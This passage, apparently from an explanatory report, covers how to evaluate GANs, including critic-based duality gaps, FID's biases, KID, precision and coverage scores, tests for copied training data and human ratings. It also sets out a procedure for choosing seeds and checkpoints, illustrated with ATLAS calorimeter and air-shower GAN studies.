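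They then had this critic score the GAN's training images and a set of test images, neither of which the critic had trained on. The estimated distance to the generated samples was much smaller for the training images, a sign that the generators had overfitted. *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) measures the same thing with two critics, one trained on data that the GAN had used and one on data that it hadn't.

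In *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) evaluated a large GAN on small ImageNet images by training a new critic from scratch every 2,000 updates. The score fell steadily throughout training. Because no critic inherited anything from the GAN's own discriminator, the trend must come from the generator. Copying the discriminator takes less compute, but the copy keeps what it learned during GAN training, including any training images it has memorized.

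A large critic can also penalize a generator that copies its training data. On CIFAR-10, a Wasserstein GAN scored 12.9 against test images, better than the 14.7 from replaying the training set. By FID, the replayed images were much better. The critic trains on 25 million generated images, so it can learn to recognize images that recur. A critic with a quarter as many channels was less sensitive to copying. In a similar test on small ImageNet pictures, 32,768 memorized images were enough to beat a GAN under the small critic, but it took more than a million under the full critic.

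These scores might favor GANs trained with a loss similar to the critic's. In *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (2018), Im, Ma and colleagues trained new critics with several GAN losses and found no such bias. For example, a least-squares GAN beat a Wasserstein GAN on digits even under the Wasserstein criterion. The scores are less reliable for comparing GANs with other kinds of model. Gulrajani and colleagues found that their critic gave a better score to a GAN than to two models trained by maximum likelihood, and they suspect this was because the critic's objective resembles the GAN's.

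### Opponents that are too strong

These methods all fail if the opponent separates every generated set from the real data perfectly, because all the generators then get the same score. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained GANs of many sizes on bedrooms and faces, for 1 to 200 epochs. On raw pixels, their tests always distinguished real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) concludes that no generative model yet passes the test on raw pixels, and that classifiers usually score well above 50% even on higher-level properties such as the outline of a face.

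A strong opponent can also rank generators badly. The earlier generator with varied samples and a faint flaw would have a minimax loss of about −0.01 against a discriminator that is 99% confident, and a classifier would reach 99% accuracy. The generator that never makes B would have a minimax loss of −0.477 and a classifier accuracy of 75%, so both measures would rank the collapsed generator as better.

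Researchers limit the opponent in several ways:

- **Fixed features.** Lopez-Paz and Oquab fed the images through a network already trained on photographs and tested its features instead of pixels. The scores then separated GANs with good samples from GANs with poor ones, but the test can no longer detect flaws that the features ignore.
- **Fixed budget.** A limit on the number of updates rewards generators whose flaws take longer to find. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest using the area under the classifier's training curve, which distinguishes a generator that the classifier exposes within 50 updates from one that takes 5,000.
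- **Limits on the slope.** Gulrajani and colleagues chose the penalized Wasserstein objective because it still distinguishes near from far when the two sets are separable.

These limits affect the scores, which can change if the opponent's architecture, budget or penalty changes. Gulrajani and colleagues warn that even different software versions can affect them, and that comparisons between studies need identical code.

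The opponent can overfit too. Grnarova and colleagues used real images from six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in place of a generator's output and got a minimax loss of −3.14. An opponent that always answers 0.5 would get a higher value, −1.386, so this one seems to have done worse than guessing on new images. *Variational Approaches for Auto-Encoding Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) checks for overfitting by comparing its critic's performance on training and test data. Training several opponents from different seeds against the same checkpoint would show how much of a difference between two checkpoints comes from the opponent.

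### Uses since 2024

Few studies have used the duality gap since 2024, and the clearest recent examples are not GANs. *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop training a model on incomplete data. The average stopping point was close to the epoch at which its method's test error began to differ from that of ordinary training. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026) offers a similar gap as an optional diagnostic for a pair of networks that estimates how strongly one signal influences another. The gap was meant for cases that need a measure that works without images, but *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture*, a GAN study of such a case, used the Wasserstein distance and a measure designed for time series instead.

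Classifier tests are much more common. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* calls them increasingly popular, and *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) uses one to check a model that imitates the sensitivity of gravitational-wave detectors. *Beyond Realism* (2026) evaluates synthetic data partly by training a separate discriminator to tell real samples from generated ones, and it also tests whether the data improve a classifier's performance.

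## Which checks compare generated samples with real data, and what do they miss?

Checks that compare generated samples directly with real ones reduce the two sets to a few numbers, so they miss any flaw that leaves those numbers unchanged.

### What FID catches and misses

FID depends only on the mean and covariance of the Inception features. With a single feature, it is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose the feature is −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the other half.

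| Generated feature values | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Copies of the real images | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve centered on 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 or +0.5, equally often | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| −1.5 or +1.5, equally often | 0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

FID detects the dropped mode in the first row. It gives a perfect score to copies of real images and also to the bell curve, even though most of the bell curve's values fall between −1 and +1, where there are no real images. The last two rows have the same score, although one generator has too little variety and the other too much.

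FID compares only the mean and covariance of Inception features, so unrealistic images can score well. Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *What FID Hides* by adjusting the pixels of 512 random-noise images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out photographs scored 58.6 (lower is better). GAN training doesn't normally optimize FID directly, so this shows that the failure is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

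A more practical worry is that a generator can get a good FID by copying its training data. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, scored randomly chosen ImageNet training images as if a generator had made them. The FID was 4.13 with 10,000 images and 0.85 with 50,000. BigGAN scored 6.67 in the same paper, so a generator that had memorized less than 1% of ImageNet and could make nothing else would get a better FID than BigGAN.

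### How many images FID needs

FID also changes with the number of generated images. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the expected score from $N$ images is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N]\approx\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images and $K$ depends on the generator. Using the same $N$ for every model therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. Suppose generator A has a true score of 10 and $K=20{,}000$, and generator B has a true score of 10.5 and $K=5{,}000$. With 10,000 images, A scores 12 and B scores 11. With 50,000, A scores 10.4 and B scores 10.6, and the order reverses. Chong and Forsyth found such a reversal between two DCGANs with the same architecture that they had trained independently.

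Chen's measurements fit the same formula. The FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, so 12.5 times as many images cut the score by a factor of 12.2.

To correct the bias in FID, Chong and Forsyth compute it at 15 sample sizes $N$, plot the scores against $1/N$, and extend the fitted line to $1/N=0$. This removes most of the bias but not the spread between training seeds.

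Very small samples fail for the more basic reason that they contain too little data to estimate the covariance matrix. For Inception's 2,048 features, that matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but 100 images supply only 204,800 numbers. Once the mean is subtracted, 100 points vary in at most 99 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 1,949 of the 2,048 directions.

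Suppose the 2,048 real features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the generator is perfect. The estimate from 100 images puts all the variance into 99 directions, each with a standard deviation of about 4.5 instead of 1. Those directions add about 1,250 to the FID, the missing directions add 1,949, and the error in the mean adds 20, for a total of about 3,200. A collapsed generator that always produced the average feature vector would score 2,048, better than the perfect one. Actual Inception features are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but the limit of 99 directions would still apply, including in the X-ray study described earlier, which computed FID from 100 images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, say a reliable estimate needs far more than 2,048 images.

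### Kernel distances

*Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proposes the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which has no such bias. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors:

$$\mathrm{KID}=\overline{k(r,r')}+\overline{k(g,g')}-2\,\overline{k(r,g)},\qquad k(x,y)=\left(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\right)^3.$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two different real images, $g$ and $g'$ are two different generated images, $d$ is the number of features, and the bars are averages over pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages have the same expected value, so the expected KID is 0 at any sample size. The paper also proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

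In the one-feature example, a generator that always gives +1 has a KID of 4 + 8 − 2 × 4 = 4. The bell curve still gets a perfect 0, because a cubic kernel depends only on averages of products of up to three features, and the bell curve matches the data on the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. KID also needs many samples to detect small changes in variety. In Chen's simulations with 100 samples in 100 dimensions, it detected a 5 to 25% narrowing of the distribution less than a quarter of the time.

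Unlike KID's cubic kernel, Gaussian kernels can detect differences beyond the third moment. Chen's diagnostic combines them with a similarity graph and separately measures whether the generated samples are spread too narrowly or too widely, which neither FID nor KID can show.

### Resizing and compression

The Inception network takes images 299 pixels wide, so most pipelines resize their images first. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that common software resizes images badly. When a program shrinks a 1,024-pixel face to 299 pixels, each new pixel should be an average of all the original pixels it covers. The usual FID programs for TensorFlow and PyTorch used a fixed-width filter that skips many of those pixels, which leaves jagged hair and noisy glasses. The two programs also gave different results.

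When the training photographs were JPEG files, compressing the generated images as well could improve FID considerably without any change to the generator. Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a standard version that filters correctly when resizing images. Any score computed from resized or compressed images has the same problem, so a comparison needs to use the same code for every checkpoint and model.

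### Inception and newer features

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of FID with human judgment. More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgments of whether images were real or fake, covering 41 generators. On the three high-resolution data sets, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. People found diffusion models the most realistic on three of the four data sets and about equal to GANs on faces, but GANs often had better FIDs.

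Inception was trained to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, which limits its features. On photographs of faces, the parts of the image that influenced FID most were usually outside the face. Stein and colleagues tested replacements trained without class labels. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and its features mostly reflect a few main objects. DINOv2 was trained on unlabeled photographs, and its features usually also reflect the layout of the whole picture. With a large DINOv2 network in place of Inception, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgments. KID and FID gave nearly the same rankings when they used the same features, so the choice of features mattered more than the choice between the two formulas.

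Vashist and colleagues' results show how much the two sets of features can disagree. Lower is better in both columns, but their scales differ.

| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 |
| StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN | 2.09 | 318 |
| IMM, one step (not a GAN) | 8.11 | 384 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 |
| JiT-H, a diffusion-type model with 99 steps | 1.65 | 80 |
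| JiT-H, tuned to make images in one step with a low FID | 0.39 | 124 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have almost the same FID, but with DINOv2 features StyleGAN-XL's distance is nearly three times DiT-XL/2's. BigGAN and IMM rank in the opposite order on the two metrics. The model in the last row was trained with FID as an objective. Its FID is about a quarter of the 99-step model's, but its DINOv2 score is worse. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for this effect, in which a generator tuned to one set of features improves much more slowly on others. A score is therefore weak evidence of a GAN's quality if its training used the same features.

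A very low FID is now weak evidence of realism. Yang and colleagues computed the FID of ImageNet's real validation images against its training images and got 1.68. Many recent generators score lower, although people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues propose FDr⁶, which divides a generator's Fréchet distance by that of the validation images and averages the ratio over six sets of features. A value of 1 means the generator's images are as close to the training data as the validation images are, and the best model in the paper reached 1.89. *FeaTok* (2026), from another group, reports FDr⁶ alongside FID for the same reasons.

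Changing the features doesn't fix every problem with FID. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that when the real images are widely scattered, FID can get worse while the samples get better. The same thing happened with DINOv2 features and with KID.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Another family of scores measures realism and variety separately. They use a ball around each image in feature space whose radius is the distance to the image's $k$-th nearest neighbor in the same set, where $k$ is often 3 or 5. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) defines each score and describes its main weakness.

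| Score | Balls around | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Real images | Share of generated images inside at least one ball | An unusual real image has a huge ball, which accepts bad samples |
| Recall | Generated images | Share of real images inside at least one ball | A bad generated image has a huge ball too |
| Density | Real images | Average number of balls around a generated image, divided by k | Can exceed 1, and samples in crowded areas hide bad ones |
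| Coverage | Real images | Share of balls that contain at least one generated image | A few samples can cover many real images |

The earlier generator that makes perfect samples of A and never makes B has a precision of about 1 and a recall of about ½, which shows that its problem is missing variety. FID gives a single number, so it can't distinguish missing variety from poor sample quality.

A set of generated samples can get an ideal density score even when one of them is bad. Salvy and colleagues give an example in which two generated points score 1.5 each because they sit where the balls overlap, and a third, far from any real data, scores 0, so the average is the ideal value of 1. They cap each point's score at 1, which lowers the average to ⅔. They also clip coverage and rescale both scores so that 0.8 means the set is as good as one with 80% good samples.

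*CADMA* (2026) corrects coverage differently, by pairing real and generated images one to one. Suppose there are 1,000 real images of A and 1,000 of B, and the generator makes 1,950 of A but only 50 of B. If the ball around each real image holds its 70 nearest real neighbors (CADMA's default), almost every ball around a real B contains at least one of the 50 generated Bs, and coverage is about 0.98. With one-to-one pairing, at most 50 Bs and 1,000 As can be paired, so the score is 0.525. In four tests with a known correct answer, on synthetic clusters and on CIFAR-10, the average error was 0.209 for coverage, 0.035 for Salvy and colleagues' clipped version and 0.027 for CADMA.

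Vashist and colleagues criticize the balls themselves. They added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 photographs and compared the noisy versions with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 throughout, although the damage was visible. This failure was likely in their test because each noisy image had its own original in the real set, which a generated image does not have. They propose the Chamfer distance instead, which has two parts. The first is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and the second is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Both rose with the noise. GANs did badly on the second distance, which fits their tendency to drop modes. But copies of the reference images would get a perfect 0 on the first distance.

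Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), *Position*, ran the broadest test of these scores, putting twelve of them through 30 pass-or-fail checks on simple artificial data. Density did best, with 18 passes, and no measure of variety passed more than 13. All twelve changed with the size of the data set, some even at around 10,000 samples. They conclude that the scores can be used to tell which of several models is better, but not whether a model is good in absolute terms. They prefer precision and the probabilistic versions of precision and recall for detecting mode collapse or dropping, and advise against plain precision and recall where outliers are likely.

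### Checks on single variables

For tables, measurements and simulations, the simplest check is to compare each variable's histogram in the real and generated data. The χ² statistic measures the mismatch by dividing the squared difference between the observed and expected counts in each bin by the expected count, then summing over the bins. The result depends on the choice of bins and ignores their order, so moving values to the next bin counts as much as moving them to the far end.

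The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest-gap measure from the earlier example of GAN digits, needs no bins. The usual test calls two samples different at the 5% level if the distance exceeds approximately

$$1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}},$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the sample sizes. For samples of 400 and 300, the threshold is 0.104. For two samples of 100,000, it is 0.006. A generator whose true distance from the data is 0.03 would therefore almost always pass the first test and almost always fail the second. Arakaki, Barello and Ahmadian (2017), in *Capturing the diversity of biological tuning curves using generative adversarial networks*, warn that with large samples even very similar distributions fail. They treat the distance as a way to follow progress and put less weight on the test's verdict. A good reference point is the distance between two separate sets of real data.

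The KS distance is also insensitive to errors at the extremes. If a generator never produces the largest 1% of values but is otherwise perfect, the distance is 0.01. Even with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated samples, the threshold is 0.019, so the test would usually miss the flaw. Such a flaw would matter for insurance claims or rainfall, where the most extreme events do the most damage. Comparing the top percentiles of the real and generated data would catch it.

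Testing more variables makes a false alarm more likely. If a table has 20 independent columns and the generator is perfect, there is a 64% chance that at least one column fails a test at the 5% significance level.

### Joint distributions and expert quantities

Generated samples can match the real data on every variable separately and still combine the variables incorrectly. For example, a table of hospital patients might have two yes-or-no columns, "in intensive care" and "on a ventilator."

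| In intensive care | On a ventilator | Real rows | Generated rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 25% |
| No | No | 45% | 25% |

In both tables, each column is "yes" exactly half the time, so checking either column alone shows no difference. But a quarter of the generated patients are on a ventilator outside intensive care, compared with a twentieth of the real ones. The correlation between the columns is 0.8 in the real data and 0 in the generated data. A χ² test on the four combinations would also catch the error. With 1,000 generated rows, taking the real percentages as exact, the statistic is 1,778, against a 5% threshold of 7.8.

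Comparing all the correlations is a useful next step, but it covers only pairs of variables. Suppose the first two columns are independent coin flips and the third is "yes" exactly when they differ. All three correlations are 0. A generator that fills the columns with three independent coin flips matches each column's frequencies and every correlation, yet half of its rows are impossible. A classifier test could detect this if the classifier is flexible enough to combine three columns.

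Single-variable checks find problems that the broader scores miss. In one of Räisä and colleagues' tests, real and generated data differed strongly in one dimension and matched in many others, and all twelve scores failed. A histogram of the differing column would have shown the problem. All twelve also failed to separate whole numbers from nearly identical decimals, mostly when the rounding was very fine, though one line of code can check whether a column of ages contains fractions.

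The best quantities to compare often come from the field that the data come from. Arakaki and colleagues fitted a model of the brain's motor cortex to recordings from 293 neurons in a monkey that held its hand in 27 positions. The generator was a simulated circuit with five adjustable parameters, trained as a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. During training, they tracked the KS distance between generated and recorded values for four quantities that neuroscientists care about, including each neuron's firing rate and the share of positions to which it responds. Three of the four ended up close to the recordings. The fourth, how well a straight-line rule predicts a neuron's response, matched less well, and they suggest this is due to how their circuit sets each neuron's threshold.

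A loss curve could not have located the problem this way. But the quantities that experts choose cover only what they thought to measure. For example, Brennan and colleagues' dark-matter clumps had the right masses but were smeared.

### Tests for copied training data

A generator can score well on FID, KID and precision by copying training images, so copying needs a separate test. The distance from a generated image to its nearest training image is misleading on its own, because a plain gray picture is close to many training images without being a copy of any. Stein and colleagues therefore used a calibrated version, which divides this distance by the generated image's typical distance to other nearby training images.

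This search found exact copies from most of the generators trained on CIFAR-10, a data set with many duplicates. It found no conclusive pixel-level copies on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms, though some generators reproduced the content of ImageNet and bedroom pictures with different pixels. The search would not detect a generator that pastes together parts of several training images.

Automated scores did much worse at detecting copying. One score, $C_T$, tests whether generated images lie closer to the training set than held-out real images do. Stein and colleagues repeated the test with held-out images in place of the training images. The models could not have memorized these images, so the signs of copying should have disappeared, but the scores hardly changed. The researchers suspect that $C_T$ responds mainly to a lack of variety, since a generator that makes only typical images stays close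 to most real ones. A second score, the share of "authentic" samples, failed the same control and seemed to measure image quality. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly with the calibrated distance, although this takes labor and tuning.

In any copying test, it is worth comparing generated images with held-out images as well as training images. If the generated images are just as close to both sets, their closeness to the training images isn't evidence of copying. Near-duplicates of training images should be removed from the held-out set first, or copying can look harmless.

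### Human judgment and its biases

Human raters are the best available standard for whether a single picture looks real. In Stein and colleagues' study, participants saw one image at a time, either generated or from the training set, and called it real or fake. The score was the share of wrong answers. With an average of about 5,000 judgments per model, the standard error is roughly 0.7 percentage points when the error rate is near 50%, or more if answers from the same person are correlated.

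The design of a human evaluation can bias its results. Stein and colleagues criticize another study that gave raters no practice and no knowledge of the training data, and asked whether images were "photo-realistic," which people can interpret in different ways. It also asked about sets of images, and one obvious fake can decide the answer for a whole set. Raters might also mistake real but unusual images for fakes, which would penalize generators with more variety. Stein and colleagues checked this with the real images in their own study, each rated by about 13 people, and found that raters did not mistake rare images for fakes.

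Even a perfect study of this kind measures only realism. The generator that makes flawless samples of A but never makes B would do as well as real photographs of A, and so would one that copies its training images. People also miss faint statistical flaws, such as the wrong pixel brightness levels in the GAN digits described earlier.

Human raters are impractical for routine monitoring. Parmar and colleagues note that large studies are too expensive to run on hundreds of model variants and checkpoints, and that the results are hard to reproduce because interface, pay or timing can differ between studies.

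## How should a seed and a checkpoint be chosen?

A good way to choose a seed and checkpoint is to train several seeds, score every saved checkpoint with an evaluation fixed in advance, and then score the best one again on samples and real data not used to choose it. The losses are useful only for finding broken runs.

### A procedure

The steps below assume that the architecture, the learning rates and the other settings are already final.

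1. Choose the checks before training. Pick one main score that suits the data, and one or two limits that any acceptable model must meet, such as a minimum coverage. Set aside two groups of real data, one for validation and one for a final test.
2. Train several runs that differ only in the seed.
3. Save a checkpoint at regular intervals, with the averaged copy of the generator if there is one.
4. Discard broken runs, but keep the checkpoints from before the break. Write down how many runs broke.
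5. Score the remaining checkpoints on the validation data, with the same code and the same number of samples each time.
6. Take the best ten or so and score them again with new latent vectors. Ignore their first scores.
7. Test the winner once on the test data, and on a property that wasn't part of the main score. If it fails and another candidate takes its place, the test data have become validation data, and the new candidate needs fresh ones.
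8. Report the scores of all the seeds, the number of failures and the number of checkpoints scored.

The interval in step 3 is a compromise. BigGAN went from its best samples to its worst within a few hundred updates, so widely spaced checkpoints can miss the best stretch of a run. Disk space and scoring time limit how closely they can be spaced.

### Why the winner needs a second score

Suppose a run has leveled off and its last 200 checkpoints are equally good. Each FID score contains sampling noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.14 for the flow-matching networks of Dufour and colleagues. On average, the lowest of 200 such scores is 2.75 standard deviations below the true value, so with that much noise the checkpoint with the lowest score will look about 0.38 better than it is.

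A new score for that checkpoint, computed from new latent vectors, doesn't have this bias, because the new vectors didn't affect which checkpoint was chosen. On average, the new score is 0.38 higher than the first.

Checkpoints usually differ in quality, so part of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead is usually real. The table assumes 200 independent checkpoints, noise of 0.14, and true scores that follow a bell curve.

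| Spread of the true scores | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead | First score too good by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.44 | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.12 |

The last row uses the spread that Dufour and colleagues found between training seeds. Choosing among seeds therefore gains a lot and adds only a small bias, while choosing among the late checkpoints of one stable run may gain almost nothing.

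Choosing the lowest of the new scores in step 6 brings back a little of the bias. With ten equally good finalists and five fresh sets of samples for each, the winner would look about 0.10 better than it is. New latent vectors also don't correct for an unrepresentative validation set. If the set happens to contain many pictures of one kind, a generator that overproduces that kind gets a better score no matter how often you measure it. Step 7 covers both problems.

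### Deploying one model or comparing methods

Someone who needs one generator can simply use the best seed, because that network is the product.

Two methods should be compared by how good a run each usually gives, because the best of many runs of a worse method can beat a typical run of a better one, as calculated in an earlier section. A fair comparison uses all the seeds of both methods and tunes both with equal effort. Kurach and colleagues, for example, tried 24 combinations of published settings and then searched 240 more combinations.

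Tuning with one seed per setting can also favor settings that often fail. Dufour and colleagues tried ten learning rates with ten seeds each. Without guidance, the average FID improved up to the highest rate, but at that rate three of the ten runs with the smallest network and one of the ten with the largest diverged. A researcher who tried one seed per rate on the smallest network would have had a 70% chance of seeing a good score at the highest rate and no sign that training could diverge.

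Running many comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Haider and Figini compared their quantum and ordinary generators at several data sizes. At one size the difference looked almost significant (p = 0.062), but the p-value rose to 0.68 after a correction for the number of comparisons. They avoided selection bias by training every model for a fixed time and running each one on the test images only once. This is a good design for comparing methods, but it misses any improvement from choosing a better checkpoint.

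### How many seeds a small budget allows

The table assumes that successful runs vary by 3% of the average FID, which is typical of the tuned GANs described earlier. The last column gives the smallest difference between two methods' average FIDs that would be significant at the 5% level with that many runs of each.

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average | Smallest significant difference |
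|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | can't be estimated |
| 3 | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 2.8% |

For deployment, three training runs give more than half the benefit of ten and protect against failure unless the recipe fails very often. Comparing methods takes more runs, and even five per method can't resolve the 1 or 2% differences that many papers report. Arakaki and colleagues advise starting from several initial values even for models as small as their simulated brain circuits, because some lead to better fits.

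To save compute, one can start many seeds and drop the ones that look worst early on. In Dufour and colleagues' networks, early rankings had a correlation of only about 0.5 with final rankings. If GANs behave the same way, dropping the worse half of ten runs after 10% of training has about a 20% chance of discarding the run that would have ended up best.

Dropping weak runs early can still be worthwhile. The plan uses as much compute as 5.5 complete runs, and its winner should be about 1.4 standard deviations better than an average run, compared with about 1.2 for the best of five or six complete runs. The gain disappears if early scores predict final scores less well than assumed here, and nobody seems to have measured that for GANs. Saving the dropped runs' checkpoints makes it possible to resume those runs if the remaining ones do poorly. Early dropping is a bad idea when comparing methods,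 because it removes slow starters and makes a method look better than its typical run.

### Particle detectors at CERN

Physicists at CERN have used a selection procedure like this on a large scale. The ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider measures the energy of particles in a calorimeter, a dense layer in which each particle sets off a shower of others. Simulating these showers with Geant4, the standard physics program, is slow, so the ATLAS team trained 300 GANs to imitate it, one for each combination of particle type and detector slice. *AtlFast3* (2021) describes the system and warns that, although all 300 are Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty, their losses are a poor guide to training quality or when to stop.

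Each GAN trained for 1 million epochs, with a checkpoint saved every 1,000. For every checkpoint, the team generated 10,000 showers at each of 15 energies, sorted them into 30 bins by total energy, and computed χ² against the Geant4 showers. They chose the checkpoint with the lowest χ² summed over the 15 energies. The average χ² fell during training, but individual checkpoints fluctuated around it, so the last one could easily have been bad. For one group of pions (a common type of particle), the chosen checkpoint was from epoch 946,000.

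BoloGAN, a later model derived from the ATLAS one, uses the same rule. *CaloChallenge 2022* (2024), the report on a competition between shower simulators, explains that total energy is chosen because it is easy to define but hard to reproduce.

The ATLAS team then tested the selected GANs on a quantity that had not been used to select them, and many failed. For photons, the GANs' average total energy agreed with Geant4 to better than 1% in almost every part of the detector, though the spread was too wide in places. But the GAN did not correctly reproduce the energy that ATLAS would reconstruct from 65 GeV photons, a failure that a check on the selection variable alone would have missed. Results for electrons were similar. The team therefore used a conventional simulator for photons and electrons and kept the GANs only for pions and related particles at middle energies, roughly 10 to 400 GeV.

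The seed and checkpoint also have to be chosen again when the reference data changes. According to *Software and computing for Run 3 of the ATLAS experiment* (2024), a new version of Geant4 produced showers with a noticeably different shape, so the team had to update the GANs' training.

Faucci Giannelli and Zhang (2023), in *CaloShowerGAN, a Generative Adversarial Networks model for fast calorimeter shower simulation*, applied the same rule to 1,000 checkpoints of an improved model. Three of their findings are useful outside physics:

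- The winning checkpoint was often not the best one for a particular energy. The energies that the model reproduced worst contributed most to the sum, so they largely decided the winner.
- Generating the samples with another seed changed the score, χ² per degree of freedom, by about 0.1. If all 1,000 checkpoints had been equally good, the lowest score would have been about 0.32 too good. The checkpoints were not equally good, so the actual bias was smaller, but the final pion score was 1.3 and a rival model's was 1.32, so even a small bias matters in that comparison.
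- Checks that had no part in the selection found a flaw. The pion GAN had the right energy in most layers of the detector, but it made too few very narrow showers, and at low energies it produced a false peak in their width. Faucci Giannelli and Zhang expect almost no effect on physics results.

Another ATLAS project, described in *Deep generative models for fast photon shower simulation in ATLAS* (2022), trained a GAN for 25,000 epochs. The team compared covariance matrices to make a loose shortlist, then picked the best epoch by looking at plots of the energy resolution and of how well the showers adapted to the detector's geometry. The paper acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias, but reports that this worked better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and a similar test, because no single test summarized many distributions over a wide range of energies. Hiding the epoch numbers from the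 person inspecting the plots would reduce the risk with no drawback.

### The air-shower study

Sometimes no checkpoint is clearly the best. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Air Shower Simulation*, Bozza, Calivà and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN on data from a detailed physics simulation of 2 million air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays set off in the atmosphere. The simulation took about 5 million processor-hours. The researchers turned each shower into a grid of 32,768 cells that counts the muons reaching the ground by momentum and distance from the shower's center.

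The team trained a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and four critic updates per generator update. Training ran for 4,000 epochs, about 74 hours on one GPU, and they saved a checkpoint every 30 epochs. At each checkpoint they generated 2,048 showers and compared the total number of particles per shower with that in the training data.

The critic's loss settled around epoch 500, but the distribution of particle numbers kept oscillating until the end of training. At some checkpoints the generator reproduced only part of the distribution. At others it covered most of the range but left out the showers with the fewest particles. Well-shaped and incomplete distributions kept alternating, so stopping at a fixed epoch could have produced either.

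Bozza and colleagues therefore kept many checkpoints instead of one. For each generator, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the generated and real particle numbers, which is easy to compute exactly for a single quantity. They kept the 57 generators from after epoch 500 with a distance of 0.1 or less, about half of the candidates. Each contributes an equal share of the final showers, and the combined set had a distance of 0.04.

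The combined distribution was visibly smoother and closer to the data than the single-checkpoint distributions shown. Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because a mixture's Wasserstein distance can't exceed the average distance of its members, so the result had to be 0.1 or less. The mixture's distance falls below that average when the members' errors partly cancel, as when one generator makes too few small showers and another too many.

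The paper describes 0.04 as a significant improvement over any single generator, but it doesn't give the distance of the best one. The comparison also favors the ensemble, because its score comes from 57 times as many showers. Even a perfect generator would have a distance of about 0.03 with only 2,048 samples from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring the best checkpoint on 100,000 showers would have shown whether the ensemble was better.

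The study also used the same training data to choose and score the generators, and it includes only one training run. Its checks on other quantities are more reassuring. The average number of muons in each region of the grid was close to the simulation, with differences typically a tenth of the signal. However, this comparison excluded sparsely filled cells, where the ensemble put too many muons.

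The ensemble needed no additional training, whereas training 57 separate GANs would have taken almost six months on the same GPU. It still generates 30,000 showers in under a minute, since each generator makes only its share. The main drawback is that a user has to store and load 57 networks. Reproducing a shower from its latent vector also requires knowing which generator made it.

### When mixing generators helps

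The idea of combining checkpoints from one run goes back to *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016), which calls the result a self-ensemble. The paper compares images that one GAN generated from the same latent vectors after epochs 72 and 73. The two sets clearly differ, and the images from epoch 73 have very few strong greens.

Mixing generators helps most when they miss different parts of the data. If the data have ten modes and each run has a 20% chance of missing any given mode, a single run covers 8 modes on average, the best of three runs covers about 9.0, and a mixture of all three covers about 9.9. *AdaGAN* (2017) found that, on toy data, restarting with new seeds and keeping the best run improved on a single GAN, and ensembles did significantly better still, even with only two or three members. Single runs also had many catastrophic failures.

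A mixture can't remove bad samples. If 10% of each member's images are unusable, 10% of the ensemble's images are too, and a mode that every member misses stays missing. For this reason, *Constrained Generative Adversarial Network Ensembles for Sharable Synthetic Data Generation* (2020) checks each GAN before adding it, which keeps out those that have diverged or collapsed. The procedure above works for ensembles if you keep every checkpoint that passes a threshold in steps 5 and 6 and test the mixture in step 7.

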